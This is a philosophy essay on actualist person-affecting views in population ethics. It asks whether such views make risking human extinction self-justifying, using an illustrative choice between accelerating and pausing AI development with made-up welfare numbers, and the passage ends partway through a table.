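# Actualist person-affecting views and the permissibility of risking human extinction

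## Which people count on actualist and rival views

Actualism, in population ethics, is the view that only the interests of people who have existed, do exist or will in fact exist count morally. If a generation makes a choice that causes human extinction, the people who would otherwise have been born later never exist. Actualism therefore gives them no claims, and the choice does not wrong them. By keeping them from existing, the choice helps to make itself permissible.

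The argument concerns only people who are never born. People alive when the catastrophe happens are actual, so they keep their full claims against being killed. An actualist can object to extinction as strongly as anyone would object to eight billion deaths. But if the argument is sound, the actualist cannot also object on behalf of the generations that would have come afterwards.

### The person-affecting idea

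Population ethics studies choices that affect how many people will ever live, or which ones. Under total utilitarianism, its simplest theory, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, and we ought to bring about the best outcome open to us. A unit of well-being adds as much to the total when it comes with a new person as when it goes to an existing one. Thornley illustrates this in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* with a choice between two donations of $4,500. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child, who goes on to live another 70 good years. A donation to the Nuclear Threat Initiative raises the chance that humanity survives the century by about one in ten quadrillion. If survival would bring a hundred quadrillion further lives of 70 good years each, the second donation adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 good years, compared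 with 70 from the first.

The natural reply is that the child exists, whereas nearly all the other years would go to people who do not exist and need never exist. This reply rests on the person-affecting intuition, which Derek Parfit, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, expressed as "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson, an early advocate, gave it its best-known form: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Greaves, in *Population axiology*, traces the slogan's appeal to a worry about procreation. If adding a happy person made the world better, we would presumably have at least some moral reason to have children because they would be happy, and many people think we have no such reason at all.

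The slogan can be read in more than one way. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, found that Narveson often relied on the more specific claim that an act cannot be wrong unless it is worse for some actual person. The extinction argument depends on this requirement, because after extinction the people who would have lived never exist to complain. McMahan also described a broader reading, on which an act is worse for people whenever some other act would have been better for people. On that reading, no one has to have a complaint, and a failure to create happy people can count against what we did. So a person can accept that morality is about what is good and bad for people and still reject the argument about extinction.

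Writers also disagree about what counts as a person-affecting view. Adler (2024), in *Narrowly Person-Affecting Axiology*, uses the principle that no outcome is better than another in any respect unless it is better for at least one person. Adler concedes that theories built on this principle have done badly in the literature for forty years. Thornley instead calls a view person-affecting if the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on their temporal or modal status, meaning whether they exist now, actually exist, or exist under every option. Thornley's test is more useful here, since a total utilitarian who thinks that existing can be good for a person could satisfy a principle like Adler's.

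### Five views and three people

A hypothetical case shows where the views differ. We can choose Accelerate, which means developing powerful AI quickly at a risk of extinction, or Pause, which means delaying it. For now, we assume that Accelerate would certainly lead to extinction in ten years and that Pause would certainly avoid it. Ada is alive today. Ben will be born next year whichever option we choose. Cleo would be born in thirty years and have a good life, but only if we pause.

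Total utilitarianism counts all three. Presentism counts only people who exist now, so of the three it counts only Ada. It excludes Ben even though he will certainly live, and will die at nine if we accelerate. Greaves doubts that presentism has any serious defenders, and explains why with a case of two possible future populations of the same size, one in bliss and the other in hell. Nobody in either population exists yet, so a presentist must call the two futures equally good.

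Writers can easily slide from actualism into presentism without noticing. The blog post *Obligations Beyond the Fetus* (2006) identifies this mistake in another writer's argument that a pregnant woman may take thalidomide because a fetus has no interests to harm. The argument treats someone who does not exist yet as if they never will, but the child will exist, have interests, and live with the birth defect.

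Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whichever option we choose, so it counts Ada and Ben but not Cleo. Peter Singer has discussed this view sympathetically, calling it the "prior existence view", and David Heyd has defended it. Comparativism compares outcomes two at a time and counts only the people who exist in both. When Accelerate and Pause are the only options, the two views count the same people.

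Necessitarianism and comparativism differ when there is a third option. Suppose we could pause in either of two ways, one of which would leave Cleo a rich world and the other a shabby one. Accelerate is still available, so Cleo's existence still depends on our choice, and a necessitarian must ignore her even when deciding between the two pauses. This seems a bad result, and Greaves presses an objection of this form. A comparativist counts Cleo when comparing the two pauses, because she exists in both. As Thornley notes, comparativists then need a further rule to turn comparisons of pairs into a verdict on three options. The objection to necessitarianism is especially strong where extinction is concerned. As long as any available option would end humanity soon, almost no future person exists under every option, so necessitarianism becomes close to presentism.

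Actualism counts Ada and Ben. Whether it counts Cleo depends on what we will do. If we are going to pause, she will be born, so she is already actual in the relevant sense, decades before her conception. If we are going to accelerate, she will never exist and has no claim.

| View | Ada, alive now | Ben, born either way | Cleo, born only if we pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Counts | Counts | Counts |
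| Presentism | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Necessitarianism | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Comparativism | Counts | Counts | Does not count when we compare these two options |
| Actualism | Counts | Counts | Counts if we pause, does not count if we accelerate |

Only the actualist row contains an "if" about what we do, and most of the problems with actualism come from that condition. Some statements of the view obscure it. In *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Earl (2017) gives the usual definition of moral actualism, that we have moral reasons regarding only those who have existed, do exist or will exist. Earl then adds that people whose existence depends on our future choices are plausibly merely possible until we have caused them to exist. With that addition, Cleo doesn't count whatever we do, and actualism becomes necessitarianism. Earl makes the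 assumption for convenience and says that distinguishing between dependently and independently existing people would work as well. The difference matters a great deal for the extinction argument, because only the strict reading, without Earl's addition, makes who has a claim depend on the choice itself.

Every view in the table implies that Accelerate is wrong as described, because it would kill Ada. The views differ in practice when Accelerate also offers Ada a benefit, such as a cure she needs, and we have to ask how much counts against Accelerate. The answer depends partly on how thoroughly a view discounts Cleo. Thornley separates "hard" person-affecting views from "soft" ones with a case in which Nicholas could live alone at welfare level 100, or live at 99 in a world that also contains Vivianne, who has a good life. Neither kind of view requires us to create Vivianne, but a soft view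 permits it if her life would be good enough, while a hard view forbids it however good her life would be, because it would make Nicholas worse off. On most of these views, the prospect of a miserable life for Cleo would also count against creating her, while the prospect of a happy life would not count in favour.

### Who has defended actualism, and why

Greaves thinks actualism is perhaps the most popular view on which only some possible people matter. Its defenders hold it for rather different reasons.

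W. V. Quine took an actualist view in a short discussion of population. He wanted a principle that would favour limiting population while still protecting the environment, and he proposed respecting the future interests of unborn people, provided that they are going to be actual. On this approach, future generations have a claim to clean air, but nobody has a claim to be brought into existence. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024) quotes him as writing, "We recognize no present unactualized possibilities." Quine had already rejected such possibilities for independent reasons. In "On What There Is", he asked whether the possible fat man in a doorway and the possible bald man in the same doorway are one possible man or two, and how anybody would decide. He thought that if there is no way to count such men, we should not say that there are any.

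Josh Parsons also moved from metaphysics to ethics. The central principle of *Axiological actualism* (Parsons 2002) is that one state of affairs is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good for the people who actually exist. Parsons thought this principle explained the procreation asymmetry, which is the belief, held by most of us, that a possible child's welfare can be a reason against having the child but never a reason for it. Daniel Cohen, a more recent defender, had the same aim. Cohen starts from the position of someone who does not yet know which world will be the actual one, and who therefore has to ask how actual people can be expected to fare. We should expect some actual person to be worse off than she could have been if we create a miserable child, but not if we decline to create a happy one.

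Others came to the view through work on abortion. Warren (1977), in *Do Potential People Have Moral Rights?*, grounds rights in what people want or have reason to want. As a first approximation, people have a right to something if, other things being equal, it would be wrong to deprive them of it. But nobody can sensibly be said to be deprived of something they neither want nor have reason to want, and someone who never exists wants nothing. McMahan thought Warren's theory was close to Narveson's and open to many of the same objections. Gustafsson also lists John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, who wrote on abortion in 1988, as defenders. Thornley finds their view presentist, necessitarian and actualist at different points, so it is hard to count on their support for actualism in the strict sense.

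Elizabeth Harman's version is the most instructive for extinction. In *Creation Ethics* (1999) she proposed the Actual Future Principle, on which an early fetus has some moral status now if it will in fact develop into a person, and none if it will die before it gets past that early stage. Her reason is that a fetus with a future will one day have the full moral status of a person, while one that dies early never has any property that would confer moral status. The principle lets her hold that early abortion needs no justification and also that some early fetuses are proper objects of love, which we may not harm. But according to the abstract of *Decisions, Moral Status, and the Early Fetus*, the decision to abort settles whether the fetus has a future, and therefore whether it has moral status, so the decision cannot be based on that status. The argument about extinction looks very similar,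 with all later generations in place of one fetus.

The match is imperfect, because Harman withholds status from an aborted fetus, which did exist, on the basis of what it never became, whereas Cleo never exists at all if we accelerate. But Harman keeps the underlying thought in *The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status* (2020), where she holds that a living being has moral status throughout its life if it is conscious at any time, and has none if it never becomes conscious. She accepts the implication that some beings with moral status could have lacked it.

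Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has since defended a view related to actualism within contractualism, the theory that right conduct is conduct we can justify to others. She argues that we owe justification to people who will in fact exist, but not to merely possible people. The Stanford Encyclopedia predicts that her view will face the same difficulties as related views. Melinda Roberts also reaches actualism's verdict on the happy child, but she gives merely possible people the same moral status as everyone else.

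### Two other theses called actualism

Philosophers use the word for two further claims, and both turn up in the same literature.

In its older, metaphysical sense, actualism is the view that necessarily, everything is actual, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate*. Robert Prevost, the present Pope, has no children but might have had some. A possibilist explains this by saying that reality includes merely possible people, some of whom could have been his children. An actualist says there are no such people, and must explain in some other way why it is true that he might have had a child.

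Quine and Parsons both moved from this thesis to the moral one, and Earl reports the general form of the argument: if there are no merely possible people, there is nobody to have moral claims. This step is less secure than it looks, because a metaphysical actualist still has to explain why it is true that Prevost might have had a child. A successful explanation should also make sense of the statement that if we had paused, somebody would have had a good life. Whether that truth gives us a reason to pause is a moral question that the metaphysics leaves open. The moral view also doesn't need the metaphysics. Some philosophers hold that everything exists necessarily, so that Cleo would exist even if we accelerate, but without a body or a mind. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, remarks that these philosophers can keep his principle about the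 value of existence if they replace "existence" with "chunkiness".

The other thesis, from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, is that what I ought to do now depends on what I would in fact do later. On the rival view, also called possibilism, it depends on what I could do later. Suppose a government could pause AI development and hold to the pause, which would be best, but would in fact abandon it within a year and restart in a worse race than before. On Jackson and Pargetter's view, the government perhaps ought not to begin the pause. On the possibilist view, it ought to begin, because beginning is the first step of the best plan it could carry out. Neither view is about whose interests count, so a person can combine either with any row of the table. Gustafsson, who needs both ideas in one argument, renames the actualist view about whose interests count the "Actual-Population Restriction"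 to keep them apart.

### Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing

Spencer holds that if we pause and Cleo is born, pausing was better for her. He relies on a principle he calls Comparability, according to which a world where a person leads a happy life is better for her than one where she does not exist, and a world where she does not exist is better for her than one where she leads a miserable life. Most people would accept this at first. The objection is that if existing was better for Cleo, never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, it is hard to see who it would have been worse for.

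Spencer sets out the objection using an actual person whose life is miserable. Comparability implies that a world without her is better for her than the actual world. According to a second principle, Accessibility, if one world is better for someone than another, it would still have been better for her if it had been actual. But if the world without her had been actual, she would not have existed, and nothing can be better or worse for somebody who does not exist. So the world without her is not better for her, and Comparability is false. John Broome, Krister Bykvist, McMahan and Parfit have all accepted Accessibility.

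Spencer rejects it, as Nils Holtug, Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz had, and offers an analogy with preference. A person can prefer never to have existed. The actual world then satisfies her preferences less well than a world without her, and we can say this without supposing that she has any preferences in that other world. Spencer thinks interests work the same way: we judge both worlds by the interests she actually has. Spencer accepts that the comparison therefore holds only in worlds where she exists.

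The strength of the reply depends on what "better for her" means. Anyone who takes it to mean that she has a higher level of welfare in one world than in the other won be persuaded, because in one of the worlds she has no level of welfare. Spencer holds that the comparison requires only one set of interests and two worlds to measure against it, not two levels of welfare. That seems reasonable for a person who exists and so has interests. Giving up Comparability also has an implication that Thornley reports many find troubling. If existing can be neither better nor worse for anyone, and nothing is worse unless it is worse for someone, then creating a person whose life is pure suffering makes nothing worse. McMahan raised the same problem in 1981 for Narveson, who insisted that conception neither harms nor benefits but still wanted to condemn the creation of miserable children.

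Ingmar Persson goes further than Spencer and holds that people who never exist are merely possible beings for whom non-existence is worse than a good life. If he is right, Cleo does have a complaint when we accelerate, and an actualist must explain why her loss should be ignored. The critique *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* argues that his reasoning is invalid as stated and that a repaired version still needs highly problematic premises.

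On Spencer's position, what actualism implies about Cleo depends on which option we take. If we pause, pausing was better for her, but if we accelerate, she never exists and accelerating was not worse for her. An actualist who rejects Comparability and considers only what is better or worse for people can't say that pausing was better for Cleo, and so can say that her good life gives us no reason to pause whichever option we take. But some versions of actualism can count her good life in favor of pausing, if we pause, without relying on Comparability. The version that Gustafsson calls Total Actual-Population Utilitarianism adds up the well-being of actual people in each outcome. If we pause, the sum for Pause includes Cleo's well-being and the sum for Accelerate includes none of hers, which doesn't require claiming that she is better off for having been born.

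## How strong actualism makes an extinction choice justify itself

Under strong actualism, we judge every option, including the ones we turn down, by the interests of the people who exist given the choice we actually make. The name comes from Caspar Hare, who set out the view in *Voices from another world* (2007) in order to reject it. Hare thinks that what would have happened to a person who never exists can sometimes matter. In Hare's definition, as Spencer quotes it, the moral status of any option, "actual or not", depends on whether its outcome is better or worse for actual people than the outcomes of the alternatives.

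Spencer restates strong actualism as three tenets and a grid of values, and goes on to defend a revised version. We can use the tenets and the grid to work out exactly what strong actualism implies about extinction.

### The three tenets and the value matrix

Suppose we must choose between option a and option b. In most moral theories, b has one value, whatever we do. Spencer lets its value depend on our choice, and V_a(b) stands for the value of option b if we choose option a. Two options then have four values between them:

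| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| If we choose a | V_a(a) | V_a(b) |
| If we choose b | V_b(a) | V_b(b) |

We make only one choice, so only one row applies to us, and we compare the options by reading across it. The two rows would be identical under total utilitarianism, but they can differ under strong actualism because our choice may affect who exists.

The tenet of Perspectival Pareto determines many of the values in the grid. For each option, it compares a and b only by how good they are for the people who exist if we choose that option. If a is better than b for at least one of these people and worse for none, a has the higher value in that option's row. If a is worse for at least one and better for none, it has the lower value. If the two are equally good for all of them, their values are equal. Spencer means this to capture the person-affecting intuition. He adds the qualification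 "things being appropriately equal" because rights, desert and equality may matter as well as people's interests, but he sets them aside.

The second tenet is Comparability, Spencer's principle about the value of existing. We need it to apply Perspectival Pareto to someone who exists under only one of the options. Under the third, Maximization, an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest value in the row for the choice we make. If only one option has the highest value, it is obligatory.

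### Joy or Nothing

In Spencer's first example, which doesn't involve extinction, we are deciding whether to create Joy, who would lead a happy life. Our choice will affect nobody else. We can suppose that we could create her by pressing a button and that she would never interact with any of us. These assumptions remove the usual reasons for thinking people are free not to have children, such as the burdens of pregnancy and raising a child.

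Suppose we create her. Joy then exists, and by Comparability our choice was better for her than the alternative. It was worse for nobody. By Perspectival Pareto, creating her has the higher value, and by Maximization it is obligatory. Now suppose we create nobody. Joy never exists, so we consider only everyone else, and they are equally well off either way. The two options have equal value and both are permissible. If we put the value of Joy's life at 10, purely for illustration, the grid looks like this:

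| | Value of creating Joy | Value of creating nobody |
|---|---|---|
| If we create Joy | 10 | 0 |
| If we create nobody | 0 | 0 |

Creating Joy is obligatory if we do it, and creating nobody is permissible if we do that. These claims are consistent because they belong to different rows. Within a row, an obligatory option makes the others impermissible, and no row here contains both an obligation to create Joy and a permission not to.

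Many people who think we need not have happy children would also say that even a couple who created Joy were free not to. Spencer denies this. He thinks our intuition is only that nobody does wrong by declining to create Joy, which is true as long as declining is permissible whenever someone declines. On his view, only people who create Joy are obligated to create her, so nobody ever violates the obligation.

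Spencer finds some support in hindsight. If we created Joy, we should be glad that we did, but if we created nobody, we should feel closer to ambivalent, since neither option looks like a mistake. Strong actualism explains this difference because it permits exactly the options that look worth choosing in hindsight. He acknowledges that there are other explanations. Chappell (2021), in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret*, follows Harman in holding that attachments we form after a choice can make gladness fitting without showing that the choice was right. For example, parents can fittingly be glad of a child they conceived recklessly. Gladness therefore seems to be fairly weak evidence that a choice was permissible.

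### Accelerate and Pause under certainty

We can illustrate the extinction case with made-up numbers. If we accelerate, the people alive today will have a total well-being of 12 over the rest of their lives, and nobody will live after them. If we pause, the people alive today will have 10 and later people will have 90. We assume that we know all this for certain and, for simplicity, leave out people like Ben, who will be born whichever option we choose.

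The figure of 12 is generous, because if extinction comes in ten years, people would have to gain more from ten years of advanced AI than they lose by dying early. Anyone who finds that implausible can instead suppose that Accelerate leaves everyone alive, healthy and rich, but unable to have children.

| | Value of Accelerate | Value of Pause |
|---|---|---|
| If we accelerate | 12 | 10 |
| If we pause | 12 | 100 |

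If we accelerate, the people alive today are the last who ever exist. Accelerate gives them 12, and Pause would have given them 10. Pause would also have given 90 to later people, but strong actualism does not count that 90 because those people never exist, so Accelerate is obligatory. If we pause, the later people do exist and their 90 counts. Pause is then worth 100 and Accelerate would have been worth 12, so Pause is obligatory.

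This goes further than Joy or Nothing. There, the people who created nobody could have created Joy without doing wrong, because the two options tied in their row. Here, existing people gain 2 from Accelerate, which breaks the tie. So on strong actualism, a generation that accelerates would have done wrong by pausing.

The three tenets alone don't produce the figure of 100. If we pause, Accelerate would have been better for the people alive today and worse for everyone born later, and Perspectival Pareto doesn't rank outcomes when some people gain and others lose. We also need a rule for weighing gains against losses. Gustafsson formulates one such rule, Total Actual-Population Utilitarianism, which sums the well-being of actual people. If we pause, later people have no well-being in the Accelerate outcome, so its total stays at 12.

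Gustafsson also formulates an average version of the rule, under which the verdict depends on how many later people share the total of 90. Suppose that two people are alive today and would have 6 each if we accelerated, while if we paused, they and eighteen later people would have 5 each. The totals are still 12 under Accelerate and 100 under Pause, but the averages are 6 and 5, so Accelerate is obligatory even if we pause. If the 90 instead went to nine later people with 10 each, the average under Pause would be about 9, and the original result would hold again. From here on, we use totals.

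Spencer discusses a case from Melinda Roberts with nearly the same structure. One option gives person A a well-being of 100, and person B never exists. The other leaves A with 0 and gives B 100. Roberts thinks the case is a problem for strong actualism. Spencer thinks the view is right that favouring A is obligatory if we do it, and that both options are permissible if we create B. His verdict on creating B also requires an assumption beyond his three tenets, that B's gain exactly balances A's loss, as it does when we add them up.

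If we compare outcomes by total well-being, an extinction choice has this structure when two conditions hold. Accelerate is obligatory if chosen whenever existing people gain anything from it, and Pause is obligatory if chosen whenever that gain is smaller than the total well-being of later people. In the example, the gain is 2 and later people would have 90. The verdicts would be the same if the gain were 0.001, or if later people would have 90 trillion. The size of the future has no effect on the verdict if we accelerate. A longtermist who points out how many people could still be born therefore strengthens the case for Pause only if we pause, in which case Pause is already obligatory.

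### Attractive and elusive permission

Spencer calls an option "attractively permissible" when it is permissible if we choose it but impermissible if we choose some alternative. Formally, let C(a) be the set of options that are permissible if we choose a. Option a is attractively permissible if it belongs to C(a) but there is some other option b such that a does not belong to C(b). An extinction choice can be self-justifying in this sense.

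In the table, C(Accelerate) contains only Accelerate and C(Pause) contains only Pause, so both options are attractively permissible. People who discuss the argument tend to focus on the permission to accelerate because it is the alarming one, but Pause justifies itself in the same way. Joy or Nothing is less symmetrical, because creating nobody is attractively permissible, while creating Joy is permissible whatever we do.

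Conversely, an option is elusively permissible if it is impermissible when we choose it but permissible when we choose some alternative. Nothing in the table is elusively permissible, but pausing would be if the numbers were different. Suppose people alive today would have 12 under either option, and later people would have miserable lives totalling minus 90. If we accelerate, the later people never exist, so the options tie at 12 and pausing would have been permissible. If we pause, they do exist, so Pause is worth minus 78 and we have done wrong. Spencer thinks that no option can be elusively permissible, and he revises strong actualism to rule this out.

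Both kinds of permission are cases of normative variance, in which what is permissible depends on what the agent actually chooses. Some philosophers reject every theory that allows normative variance.

### When the permission to accelerate applies

Strong actualism permits us to accelerate, and so to risk extinction, only if we do in fact accelerate. If we pause, accelerating was never permissible, partly because of the welfare of everyone born later.

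Somebody might argue today that we may accelerate because, once we have, nobody will exist who has a complaint. On strong actualism, this argument establishes only that Accelerate is permissible if chosen. Whether Accelerate is permissible also depends on what we are going to do. The argument's conclusion is true if people are persuaded and accelerate, but if they are unpersuaded and pause, the conclusion was false even when the argument was first made.

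Thirty years after a pause, Cleo could truthfully say that accelerating would have been wrong, and cite her own life as part of the reason. Thirty years after Accelerate, in the version where people survive but have no children, an old woman could truthfully say that her generation was right to accelerate. The two don't contradict each other, because they are talking about what was permissible in different worlds. Under strong actualism, whichever choice we make in this case will turn out to have been the one we were obligated to make.

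The hindsight test supports the view less here than it did in Joy or Nothing. If the options that look worth choosing in hindsight are exactly the permissible ones, then the old woman should be glad that her generation accelerated. Even ambivalence would be a mistake, because the two options don't tie in her row. But it is hard to believe that someone who wished humanity had continued would be making a moral error. An actualist can reply that her regret concerns something other than people's interests, such as the loss of science or music, and that Perspectival Pareto sets such things aside. That reply seems fair, but it means that the comparison of 12 against 10 doesn't settle whether Accelerate was permissible all things considered.

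The result also depends on who counts as actual. Spencer counts everyone who ever exists. Chappell prefers to say that we may give some priority to antecedently actual people, who will exist whatever we choose. Cleo would not get this priority even if we are going to pause, because her existence depends on our choice. If we gave no weight to people whose existence depends on our choice, the comparison would be 12 against 10 in both rows. But Chappell's partiality is modest, and he thinks we have some reason to create good lives. With the numbers above, Pause would have the higher total as long as a unit of well-being for later people counted for more than a forty-fifth of a unit for people alive today.

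Spencer and Chappell argued about this in the comments on Chappell's post, using a case in which we must create either Joy or Lesserjoy, who would be happy but less so. On Spencer's view, we are obligated to create whichever of them we do create, the same pattern as in the Accelerate and Pause table. Chappell finds it perverse to deliberately choose the less happy life when there is no reason to favour it. Spencer replied that he can see why it might matter morally whether a person exists, but not why it should matter when the person exists. He added that if Lesserjoy travelled back in time to before the choice, Chappell's view would make it unclear whether creating her was permissible.

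Chappell replied that timing is not the issue, because someone who is still deciding has to treat their choice as open, and therefore has to treat it as open whether Lesserjoy will be actual. He suggested that Spencer might be judging choices by all the facts, including future ones, while he himself was judging them by the information available to the person choosing. If so, both could be correct about different questions. We could use Spencer's approach to judge whether a generation that accelerated had acted permissibly, while Chappell's would be more useful to a generation that was still deciding.

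### How the rival views judge the same choice

Total utilitarianism, presentism and necessitarianism give the same verdict whatever we do, because what we choose makes no difference to whom they count.

| View | If we accelerate | If we pause |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | We did wrong (12 against 100) | We did what was obligatory (12 against 100) |
| Presentism and necessitarianism | We did what was obligatory (12 against 10) | We did wrong (12 against 10) |
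| Strong actualism | We did what was obligatory (12 against 10) | We did what was obligatory (12 against 100) |

Strong actualism agrees with total utilitarianism if we pause and with presentism if we accelerate, so it is more favorable to a pause than the other two person-affecting views in the table. If a generation pauses and gives up 2 units so that later people can have 90, presentism implies that it acted wrongly, while strong actualism implies that pausing was its duty.

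Presentism and necessitarianism share a row only because we left Ben out. Suppose we include him, with a well-being of 1 if we accelerate and he lives nine years, and 8 if we pause and he lives a full life. A presentist still compares 12 with 10 and favours Accelerate, but a necessitarian now compares 13 with 18 and favours Pause. If we accelerate, a strong actualist also compares 13 with 18, so Accelerate is now wrong even if we choose it, and it no longer justifies itself.

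One child is enough to have this effect only because the numbers are small, but the same point applies to large populations. The longer humanity lasts before the catastrophe, the more people will have been born, and they will be actual people with complaints about dying early. Accelerate therefore justifies itself most easily when extinction comes soon, or when it comes about through childlessness and cuts no lives short. This reasoning assumes that the same children would be born in those years whichever option we chose, which is doubtful.

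### How much rests on Comparability

On Spencer's version of strong actualism, if we pause, the case for Pause depends on the claim that Accelerate would have been worse for the later people. Those people would never have existed under Accelerate, so the claim requires Comparability, which many philosophers reject. Pummer reports in *The Worseness of Nonexistence* that many are strongly attracted to the view that one state of affairs can be better or worse for a person than another only if the person exists in both, and that many find it incoherent to deny this.

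Suppose they are right, and we pause. Later people exist and have good lives, but never existing would not have been worse for them, so they have no complaint against Accelerate. People alive today would have been better off under Accelerate. If each of them would have gained, as in the version where everyone lives on without children, then Accelerate would have been better for some actual people and worse for none. By Perspectival Pareto, it has the higher value. The grid becomes:

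| | Value of Accelerate | Value of Pause |
|---|---|---|
| If we accelerate | 12 | 10 |
| If we pause | 12 | 10 |

Accelerate is now obligatory whatever we choose, so its justification no longer depends on our choosing it. The verdict is the same as the presentist's, even though the view still counts Cleo as an actual person if we pause. She could be standing in front of us, happy to be alive, and we would have to say that the choice that led to her birth was wrong. Philosophers who reject Comparability usually do so without any view about extinction in mind. But combined with the rest of strong actualism, their position requires extinction in this case, whereas Spencer's allows it only if we choose it.

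An actualist who rejects Comparability could still get the 100 from Total Actual-Population Utilitarianism. But in the version where every existing person gains from Accelerate, the sum ranks Pause above Accelerate, even though Accelerate would have been better for some actual people and worse for none. This contradicts Perspectival Pareto and the idea that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone. Many people become actualists because of that idea, so they would lose much of their reason for holding the view.

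Comparability implies that a happy life is better for Cleo than never existing, but not how much better. The table's figure of 90 also assumes that well-being is measured from a zero point at which a life is exactly as good for someone as never existing. This assumption is fairly harmless in the example, because any figure above 2 would give the same verdict.

Some recent work supports comparing existence with non-existence. In *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2022) argue that the main metaphysical argument against such comparisons proves too much, so even if existing can't be better for a person than not existing, that argument can't be the reason. *Glad to be alive* (2023) defends the claim that if a person exists, her existence can be better or worse for her than never having existed. An actualist needs only this conditional claim, because it supports the later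 people's complaint in the row where we pause without implying anything about people who never exist.

Spencer confines these comparisons to worlds where the person exists, so he rejects Necessary Comparability, a stronger principle on which Pause would be better for Cleo than Accelerate even in a world where she is never born. Even if that principle were true, a strong actualist could leave Cleo out because she is not actual, and the top row would stay at 12 against 10. But the actualist could no longer defend the permission to accelerate by saying that nobody is worse off for never being born.

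## Risk of extinction and the identity of future people

In the examples so far, Accelerate was certain to end in extinction. People who favour building powerful AI quickly usually expect humanity to survive it, so a more realistic example makes extinction a risk. This changes the problem for an actualist, because luck as well as our choice now determines who is actual. A generation that accelerates will have descendants if humanity survives, and none otherwise.

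Suppose, as before, that Pause gives existing people 10 and later people 90. Accelerate has a 10% chance of killing everyone, in which case existing people get 0 and there are no later people. Otherwise, existing people get 14 and later people 90. These numbers are again made up. We add up the well-being of actual people, counting someone as getting 0 from an option under which they never exist. For now, we also assume that the same later people would be born after a pause as after a successful acceleration.

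### A gamble with the same later people

We usually judge a gamble by its expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. Suppose we accelerate and everyone dies. Only people alive today ever exist, so only they count. Accelerate gave them a 90% chance of 14, an expected value of 12.6, and Pause would have given them 10, so Accelerate was right. Now suppose we accelerate and it works. Later people exist and count too. Accelerate then had an expected value of 90% of 104, or 93.6, compared with 100 for Pause, so Accelerate was wrong.

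The generation that gambled therefore acted rightly only if the gamble killed everyone. If we judge the options by their actual results instead, the verdicts reverse:

| | We accelerate and everyone dies | We accelerate and it works |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by expected value | Right (12.6 against 10) | Wrong (93.6 against 100) |
| Judged by results | Wrong (0 against 10) | Right (104 against 100) |

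The same thing happens at risks other than 10%. Judged by expected value, Accelerate is right whether or not extinction occurs if the risk is below about 3.8%, and wrong either way if the risk is above about 28.6%. Between those figures, whether it is right depends on whether extinction occurs. A larger future lowers the bottom of this range, to about 0.04% if later people would have 9,000 instead of 90. The upper limit doesn't change, because it depends only on what existing people stand to gain.

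If we pause, Pause is right by expected value, at 100 against 93.6 for accelerating. Judging it by results is harder, because we have to know what would have happened if we had accelerated. Pause was wrong if acceleration would have worked (100 against 104) and right if it would have killed everyone (100 against 0). Spencer assumes for simplicity that there is always a fact about what would have happened, so that for each option, exactly one world would be actual if we chose it. There may be no such fact about a technology we never built. Hare discusses obligation and regret in cases like this and concludes that what you have most reason to do can differ from what a fully informed, benevolent observer would want you to do.

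### Which reading to take, and moral luck

The expected-value reading simply combines strong actualism with the standard treatment of risk, but it is hard to defend. On this reading, we use the fact that everyone died to decide that later people don't count, then ignore it when working out how well existing people did. If we may look at the outcome to see who exists, we should also be able to look at it to see what happened to them.

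Judging acts by their actual results avoids this inconsistency and fits Spencer's definitions. It also removes the self-justification, as long as the same later people would be born either way. Whether or not we choose Accelerate, it is wrong if it would kill everyone, because the people who die would have been better off under Pause, and it is right if it would work.

A generation that is still deciding can't use this test, because it doesn't know how the gamble will turn out. The test also approves of taking a 99% risk of extinction if humanity happens to survive. Philosophers often deal with such cases by distinguishing what we objectively ought to do, given all the facts, from what we subjectively ought to do, given our information. An actualist could judge by results in the objective sense. When judging what we subjectively ought to do, an actualist might weight each person's claims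 by the chance that they will exist, since we don't know who will be actual. That seems better than using the actual outcome to decide whose claims count and probabilities for everything else.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term "moral luck" in the 1970s for cases in which we judge people partly by things they could not control. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement, and we judge him much more harshly if someone is walking there. Luck plays the same role if actualists judge acts by their results, since a generation that takes the gamble then acts wrongly only if it loses. The same is true of any other theory applied this way. A total utilitarian who judged acts by their results would compare 0 with 100 after a catastrophe and 104 with 100 after a success.

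Actualism judged by expected value reverses the usual role of moral luck, as though a drunk driver who killed a pedestrian had been entitled to drive and one who got home safely had not. In Williams's example, by contrast, a painter loosely based on Gauguin abandons his family for his art, and his choice can be justified only if he succeeds in painting great pictures. Someone who doubts that moral luck exists can say that both drivers did the same wrong and that one simply has more to regret. The actualist can't say this about risking extinction, because luck determines which act was wrong. The oddity comes from actualism, since a total utilitarian who uses expected values compares 93.6 with 100 whatever happens.

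### When different people would be born

The assumption that the same people would later be born either way is almost certainly false. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm cell, and conception even a split second later would probably have involved a different sperm cell and produced someone else. Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented. Powerful AI would presumably disrupt people's lives at least as much as railways did.

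In Parfit's best-known version of the non-identity problem, a community decides to deplete its natural resources. For two centuries people are slightly better off than they would have been under conservation, but after that the quality of life is much lower. Conservation would have changed who met whom and when they conceived, so the people who live in the depleted world would never have existed under it. If their lives are worth living, depletion was not worse for them or for anyone else. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, the community did nothing wrong, which is very hard to believe.

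We can now suppose that acceleration and a pause would lead to entirely different later people:

| | We accelerate and everyone dies | We accelerate and it works | We pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by expected value | Right (12.6 against 10) | Right (93.6 against 10) | Right (100 against 12.6) |
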